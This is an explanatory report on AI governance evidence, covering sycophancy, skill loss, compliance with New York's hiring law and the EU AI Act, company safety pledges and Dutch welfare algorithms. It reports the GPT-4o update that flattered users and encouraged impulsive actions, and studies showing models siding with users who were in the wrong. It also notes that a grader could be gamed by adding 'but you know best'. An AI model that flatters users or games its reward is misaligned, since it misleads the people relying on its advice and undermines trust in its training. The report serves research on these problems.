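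In the same ratings, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell well below average when users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that went against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Developers can therefore detect some bad advice from users' regret, but not advice that leaves users confidently mistaken.

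### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings, so what users like in the moment can shape how the next version behaves. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after something like this happened. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), makes it possible to follow the steps:

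1. Users rated ChatGPT's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually before they could know how the advice would turn out.
2. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies.
3. OpenAI added the ratings to the reward, the score that training teaches a model to raise.
4. Together with other changes, this weakened the main part of the reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
5. Before the launch, standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.
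6. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

A reward can favour flattery without anyone intending it. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 9 out of 10 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 7.5. If approval counts for 20% of the reward and quality for the rest, the candid reply wins by 8.4 to 7.1. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.3 to 7.2 for the same users and replies.

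OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Its published rules for model behaviour already prohibited flattery, which shows that a written principle does little if training rewards something else. The company noticed the problem quickly because the flattery was obvious, and a milder version might have stayed in place for months.

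Removing raw ratings from the reward may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answer. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the unselected ones, so the model avoided the bias in users' ratings but did not reduce disempowerment.

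A developer could add a training signal that rewards support for autonomy, but would have to define such support carefully. In this experiment, the program that judged replies sometimes passed advice that included a phrase such as "but you know best" and failed the same advice without it. Training an assistant on such judgements might only teach it to add the phrase.

### What flattering advice does to people

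In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether users who like flattery still ignore it when they decide what to do. The study included 2,405 people in the United States.

They first measured how often 11 models from several companies approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

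In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict of this kind and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering chatbot in this experiment approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

After one conversation with the flattering chatbot, participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other chatbot, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of flattering replies 9% higher, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.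 The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, which may partly explain the effect.

Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI system weakened the effect. The second result raises doubts about laws that rely on disclosure, such as California's rules on companion chatbots, because a chatbot can persuade people that they did nothing wrong even when they know it is a machine.

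The experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise. They also compared two kinds of chatbot without a group that received no advice, so part of the gap could come from the critical replies making people doubt themselves. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who had done nothing wrong might have been right not to apologise. The case against flattery is strongest where other people had clearly judged the user to be wrong.

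### Four weeks with a chatbot

It takes more than one conversation to show whether people come to depend on an assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Everyone had to use it for at least five minutes a day.

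The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. No version was clearly best on all four measures.

Heavier use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less contact with people, whichever version participants had. But participants chose how long to spend beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one. It does suggest that changing the voice or topic has modest effects compared with the differences between light and heavy users.

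Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological or social well-being, and in one, people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### Answers, hints and what people can do alone

Skill is easier to test than good judgement, because an examiner can take the assistant away and see what the person can still do.

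Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic and students practised problems, then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a tutor based on the same model that gave hints instead of solutions.

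| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who used the ordinary chatbot produced better work but learned less without noticing. The tutor's design prevented most of this harm. Its users scored far better in practice than students without AI, but no better in the exam.

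The tutor also differed from the ordinary chatbot in accuracy, not just in giving hints. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the chatbot got the right answer only about half the time. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from accuracy. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would reduce that part of the problem, but students could still copy the answers.

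Adults learning at work face a similar trade-off. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the full, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored about 50% and the other group about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15% (the paper gives 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI system's work. Those who worked without AI had met more errors and had to fix them unaided. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, but everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

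Screen recordings showed that people with the same assistant used it in very different ways:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
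| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored as well as the average person without AI and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything. This suggests that learning need not add much time. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. Assigning everyone to do so might not produce the same scores.

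In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in a second run, about 25% still did. If a workplace offers a hint-only assistant, some staff will probably use a different one.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reports that access to AI raised people's unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations in one trial. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, unaided scores fell, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan concludes that the design of the interaction greatly affects the outcome, and that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

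### Recent designs that leave the thinking to the user

Designers often try to prevent over-reliance by adding effort, such as a delay before an answer appears. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that they should instead decide which parts of an activity to leave to the person. Waiting 30 seconds for a solution gives a student no extra practice in mathematics, but having to choose the method does. The paper cites a trial in which an AI tutor made students complete the reasoning themselves. They learned more, and in less time, than students in an active-learning class.

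*AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a tool that teaches people by having them act in simulated scenarios. Its users learned 0.56 standard deviations more than users of an ordinary assistant, but the study was small, and the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from trivial (0.10) to very large (1.05). The tool's advantage over a chatbot instructed to act as a teacher was smaller (0.34) and could have been due to chance. Simply instructing a chatbot to teach may therefore provide much of the benefit of an elaborate design.

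*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving users feedback on their own thinking made them hand less of the work to an assistant. That is encouraging, but handing over less doesn't guarantee that they keep the skill. Someone could do more of the work and still learn little, or hand over only the parts they already know.

All these designs aim to support learning. Far fewer trials test whether an assistant can help adults keep to their own values when they ask for personal advice, the area where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potential harm.

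### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

Students and new programmers may fail to acquire a skill, but Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether experienced doctors lose a skill they already have. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

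In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before they began using AI and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. If the drop reflects a real loss of skill, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every hundred patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so experience may offer little protection against losing skill.

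But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other changes could explain the result. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies with or without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Doctors may also have looked less carefully when the AI was off, a habit they could correct more quickly than a lost skill. The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, but it gives hospitals a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI.

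### Is it paternalistic to make people think?

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to write a message ending her relationship. It could write the message, ask what she most wants her partner to understand and then write it, or decline and tell her to use her own words. An adult who knows what she wants may find the question irritating and the refusal insulting. She could ask a friend to write the message without justifying herself. If designers override her request because they think she should reflect more, they replace her judgement with their own, which Sharma and colleagues count as a way of disempowering someone. Sharma and colleagues also accept that users' approval of conversations like this may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

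This objection has some weight. About 0.9% of all conversations had moderate or severe potential for action distortion, and 0.018%, or about one in 50 of those, showed signs that it had occurred. If the assistant interrupted every conversation that had this potential with a question, it would bother 49 users with no visible problem for each one who showed signs of harm. Even if five times as many users were actually harmed, nine in ten interruptions would go to people who didn't need them.

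One reply is that people can choose such a design themselves, as a programmer does when she asks for hints because she wants to learn. This fully answers the objection, but it helps only those who choose it, and someone tired or in a hurry can switch the hints off when they would be most useful. A stronger version would let users commit in advance, for instance by setting their assistant in January to withhold full solutions until an exam in June.

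The other reply is that people later regret having deferred. Users who had acted against their values gave low ratings, which supports this reply for messages and decisions. But regret is a poor guide to false beliefs, because users who had adopted them remained satisfied. It may also come too late to protect skills, since the students in Bastani and colleagues' study did not realise what they had failed to learn. Designers who rely on regret would have to claim that people would object if they knew more, which is sometimes true but can be claimed by anyone who wants to overrule someone else.

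The objection doesn't apply to flattery. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" has asked for a judgement, and an honest answer leaves them free to ignore it. An assistant that tells them what they want to hear has failed to do what they asked, however much they like the result. Leaving things as they are isn't neutral either, because a developer that trains its model on approval has already chosen a design, partly in its own commercial interest.

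This suggests different rules for different cases. Developers can reduce flattery for everyone without being paternalistic. For adults who want a task done, a brief, optional question is easier to justify than a refusal. Schools and employers that train beginners have a stronger reason to insist on hints, since students have enrolled to learn and hospital patients depend on their doctors' skills. Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before autonomy for a user in acute crisis.

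Teaching people to recognise the problem would avoid restricting them. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes letting students experience an assistant's flattery and mistakes in low-stakes exercises, on the theory that mild exposure builds resistance. Short videos based on the same theory have helped people recognise manipulation online. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested the theory for AI assistants, and his own evidence is informal observations from courses he taught. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted flattering advice even when they knew its source, so information alone may not be enough.

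### A two-year trial

Fan proposes linking records of how people use AI, with their consent, to independent tests of their abilities, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. A trial that also covered personal decisions could address the dispute over paternalism. It would randomly give adults one of four versions of the same assistant for two years:

- the ordinary version;
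- a version trained to avoid flattery but otherwise identical;
- a version that asks a question or gives a hint first, with the full answer one click away;
- a version that lets users decide at the start of each month when it should hold back, and makes them wait a day to change their minds.

At the start, participants would write down what they value and which skills they want to keep or acquire. Every six months, they would do tasks in those areas under supervision and without AI. They would also review a sample of their important decisions from six months earlier and say whether they still agreed with them. Independent assessors would check some of the facts behind those decisions, without knowing which version each participant had, because people can stay content with a false belief.

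A trial needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in unaided skill between two versions. If a quarter dropped out, the trial would need to recruit about 2,100 people in total. Serious regret is rarer, so detecting a difference in it would take many more people. For example, if 4% of users of the ordinary version seriously regretted a decision, showing that another version reduced this to 3% would take about 5,300 people in each group.

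At the end, participants would see their own results and choose which version to keep. If participants given hints kept more of their skills and then chose to keep the hints, it would be hard to call the design paternalistic. If they kept more of their skills but still preferred full answers, protecting those skills would conflict with what informed adults want, and more data on skill could not settle which should come first.

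Some participants would also use other assistants, as the programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's early runs. The researchers should record this but keep everyone in their original group for the main comparison, because a design that drives people to a more obliging competitor hasn't protected them. Someone other than the developer should run the trial and own the data, since the ordinary version might be both the most popular and the most harmful.

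## Do companies and public bodies follow the rules?

The EU has delayed its rules for hiring software, so nobody can yet tell whether employers will obey them. New York City has regulated such software since July 2023, and academics and state auditors have examined the results.

### What New York's hiring law requires

The law covers software that scores, classifies or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use such a tool only if it does three things:

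- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and what it will assess, at least ten business days in advance.

An employer that breaks the law can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation.

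The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. It divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that published a ratio of 0.5 could keep using the tool under this law, though it might lose a discrimination case under another.

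The law therefore relies on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, and the risk of lawsuits is supposed to push employers towards fairer tools. Much also depends on the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

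### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it replaces human discretion or "substantially assists" it. The city's rules define this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two firms buy the same software. One gives the software's score 60% of the weight in its decision and a recruiter's rating 40%, so the law applies. The other weights them equally, so the law doesn't apply. Each firm judges for itself whether the law covers it, and an applicant can't see which weighting it uses.

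In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students tested what an applicant could find out by searching the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. If the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer might have ignored the law, but it also might not use hiring software, might have decided that its software is out of scope, or might have put the report where nobody could find it. It might also have emailed the notice to applicants, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply for the jobs.

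Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't treat missing documents as a breach because they don't know whether the law applied. The students' search didn't show how many of the 267 employers used tools covered by the law. If all of them did, 14 audit reports would mean that 5% had published one. If only 28 did, the rate would be 50%, and if only 14 did, it would be 100%.

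Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, although nobody knows whether its applicants were better off as a result.

The audits that employers publish are weak evidence about the tools that other employers use. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Withholding a bad result could make financial sense, because an employer that breaks the law every day for a year risks at most $547,500 in fines, while publishing the result could help someone win a larger discrimination case.

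The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, so compliance may be different in, say, warehouses or restaurants.

### What the city's own checks missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

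New York City relies mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, its law on hiring software. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's public hotline never reached the department responsible, and that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Under these conditions, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

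The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. At that rate, it would have a better than even chance of missing all of the next ten breaches. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the review could not show how many others should have published one and didn't.

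Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law does allow this, but that the department rarely does it. The department replied that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though an agency that rarely looks for breaches will have little evidence of them even if they are common. It accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the auditors had found.

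Public bodies can be just as hard to check. Local Law 144 covers city agencies as well as private employers, but City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson said the annual list published in March 2026 contained a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be using more tools or reporting them more honestly, and the list can't show which tools they left out.

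### The first months of AI Act enforcement

The EU's bans on manipulation, exploitation and certain other practices have applied since February 2025. The European Commission announced the start of their enforcement on 30 July 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities are responsible for enforcement for most AI systems. Their representatives compared experiences with the bans in Brussels on 18 November, but Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no cases. Individual countries may still have made decisions, and the lack of reported cases doesn't show that companies are obeying the bans, since manipulation can be hard to detect from outside a company.

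It is also unclear how ready the national authorities are. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* says that member states are "expected" to designate authorities and give them enough resources, which does not show that they have done so. At EU level, the Commission's AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts and several channels for reporting problems. The office's complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate tool lets company insiders report anonymously. The Commission could test both tools with mock reports, as New York's auditors did with the hotline.

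Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models has been more visible. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

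Some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish a summary is much easier to check than New York's, because it applies to general-purpose models however customers use them. But a missing summary does not prove a breach, since providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

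In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed up its requests with its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their letter implies that the Commission had not yet used those powers on these companies. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

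A lack of fines would not by itself mean that the rules had failed. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. If most of the 30 companies publish their training summaries after receiving a letter, the rule will have changed their conduct without a penalty. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

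### Promises that companies made voluntarily

Companies have also made commitments that no regulator can enforce. In 2023, AI companies made several to the White House, including commitments on security testing and labelling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their public conduct against these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%.

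The White House had set up no way to monitor progress, and many of the promises were vague. The scores also rely on public information, so a company may score low simply because it disclosed little. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which companies did best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content, and worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Differences in disclosure may explain part of this gap, because outsiders can look for a watermark, while companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret.

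A promise to publish something is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. By November 2025, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that combined the best practices already in use at its competitors would have scored 54%. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that there are no standardised external audits of compliance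 with these frameworks.

Much of what outsiders know about compliance therefore comes from the companies. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. According to its policy history (Anthropic (2026)), the company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The absence of reported lapses at a company does not show that it complied, because it may not have checked.

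### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy, first published in September 2023, linked safeguards to what a model could do. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company had to add stricter protections. If the company couldn't add the required protections in time, it had to pause development and deployment. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause.

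This pledge was never quite unconditional, though many people had understood it that way. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. The original version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. Williams and Freund say the company still gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

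Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers. Competition was behind much of the change. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

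The new policy keeps existing safeguards and adds a public list of non-binding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Since April 2026 it has also stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause.

Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own commitments without publishing comparable reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that its risk reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. But their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy. They prefer openness about what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger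 expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's earlier policy did affect its conduct. The company says it developed better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content in order to comply, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. It then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to become much harder. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that companies will try harder to avoid a limit the more it costs them. The case can't show whether Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy.

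### Do ethics codes replace law or lead to it?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for publishing ethical principles to look responsible and avoid binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the EU's ethics guidelines, which he had helped write as a member of the expert group. He complained that the group, in which industry was heavily represented, had removed the draft's "red lines", which were non-negotiable limits on certain uses of AI.

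There is also some evidence that codes of ethics do little to guide the people who build software. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a study in which 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem. Participants who were told to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a large professional association for computing, did not make detectably different decisions from the others.

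This result is evidence against the idea that a document changes behaviour by itself. It is weaker evidence about codes that managers enforce, for instance by refusing to release a product that fails a safety test. Participants also said only what they would do in imagined situations, with no job or deadline at risk, so they might act differently at work.

Codes can, however, be a basis for laws. Williams and Freund write that frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU build on companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own policy, though it has an interest in saying so. The EU also followed its voluntary 2019 guidelines with the AI Act. The Act bans some forms of social scoring, one of the practices that had concerned Metzinger. Lawmakers might have passed the Act without the guidelines, but the guidelines clearly didn't prevent it.

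A law based on voluntary codes can have the same weaknesses as the codes. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly uses companies' own frameworks to hold them accountable. If a framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, a law requiring the company to follow it adds little, because hardly anything the company does would count as a breach.

One way to judge whether a company is ethics washing is to see whether it supports making its own promises compulsory. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic thinks no company can manage the risks alone, it should press harder for regulation than it has.

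### Data that could settle the question

New York could remove much of the uncertainty with a register in which every employer above a certain size lists the hiring software it uses and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, briefly explains why. Researchers would then know how many employers should have published an audit. Collecting the audits in one place would also save job seekers and researchers from searching hundreds of websites.

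Some employers would leave tools off the register, so the city would also need to inspect employers at random. If inspectors visited 200 employers and found 20 breaking the law, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 14%. If they found none, the city could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1.5%, but only if the inspectors caught every breach. If they caught one breach in 17, as the department may have done in its earlier review, the rate could be as high as 25%.

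Inspectors and auditors would need to see the software and its data. Employers often can't provide this access because they rent their tools from vendors, so a law has to place duties on vendors too. Inspectors would also need to check how recruiters use the scores in practice, because that determines whether Local Law 144 applies.

Incident reports are hard to interpret because their number can rise when companies become more honest as well as when their systems become more dangerous. A regulator could compare them with incidents that journalists, researchers or victims discovered independently. If companies had already reported 45 out of 50 such incidents, their reports would probably be fairly complete, but if they had reported only five, a year with few reports would be weak evidence that few incidents had happened.

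The EU's delay makes it possible to test whether the law itself changes conduct. The high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, eight months before they apply to systems built into regulated products. Researchers could start measuring both groups in 2027, recording how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the software and whether they have the authority to stop it. If the second group improved eight months after the first, that would be good evidence that the rules caused the improvement. Some companies will prepare early, which would make the gap harder to detect, so the measurements need to begin well before the first deadline.

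## Have safeguards stopped harm in practice?

Compliance rates can't show whether safeguards work, because a company can harm people while obeying every rule, and a city can prevent harm without being required to. People can learn more from individual cases if they interpret them carefully.

### Why prevention is hard to prove

If a city tests welfare software, finds that it would accuse innocent families and cancels it, there are no accused families to count. Crediting the test with preventing harm therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The software might have harmed hundreds of people, or a manager might have noticed the fault in the first week.

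Known cases are also a poor sample of all cases, because failures are more likely to be reported than successes. Suppose 100 systems would each cause serious harm if nobody intervened, and safeguards stop 80 of them. Journalists find all 20 failures, because people lost money and complained, but hear about only five of the successes. Safeguards would then have worked in 20% of the known cases (5 of 25), but in 80% of all cases.

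The bias can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose safeguards stop only 20 of the 100 systems, companies announce all 20 successes, and victims discover only five of the 80 failures. Safeguards would seem to work 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, has investigated welfare fraud software in five European countries. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that its journalists had fought for over a year to get code and data in other investigations, while Amsterdam complied at once. The city had taken unusual care over its software and so had less to hide. Amsterdam's system, the best-documented attempt to build such software responsibly, is therefore probably better than average.

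For each case, it helps to ask what harm was at stake, which safeguard acted, whether it acted before or after the harm, and what would probably have happened without it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had made only small mistakes, such as leaving a signature off a contract. The authority demanded large sums back immediately, and some families lost their homes.

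AI was part of the problem. In 2013 the authority adopted a model that learned to predict which claims were likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the model was a first filter, and officials then examined the claims with the highest scores. There was a human in the loop, but the officials couldn't see what had produced a score, so they couldn't tell whether it was high because of a suspicious figure or the applicant's nationality.

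Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm a "leading role" in the scandal, while Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of it. Amnesty's view fits the evidence better. A parliamentary inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), blamed a rigid law with no hardship exception, an "all or nothing" approach to recovering money, and courts that accepted this approach until October 2019. Under that approach, a family that had received €8,000 but failed to pay €200 of its own share of the childcare costs might have had to repay the full €8,000. But the inquiry did not assess how much the model contributed, because its remit excluded risk profiles.

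The model influenced who came under suspicion, and the law determined how severe the consequences were. Removing nationality as an input might have spread the accusations more evenly, but they would still have ruined families. A more proportionate law would have reduced the harm even if the model had stayed biased.

Several safeguards failed. The tax authority did not assess the model's effect on human rights before using it. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, so they couldn't defend themselves. Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who didn't know the rules. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the government saw this as an isolated case.

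The authority also had a financial reason not to examine fraud allegations too closely. According to Amnesty International, it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its checks. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned in January 2021, after most of the harm had been done.

### The court ruling against SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was another Dutch system for detecting fraud. It let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of personal data, including work, taxes and housing, and flagged people for possible investigation. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* says public bodies used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. A report marking someone as a risk could stay on file for two years without that person knowing.

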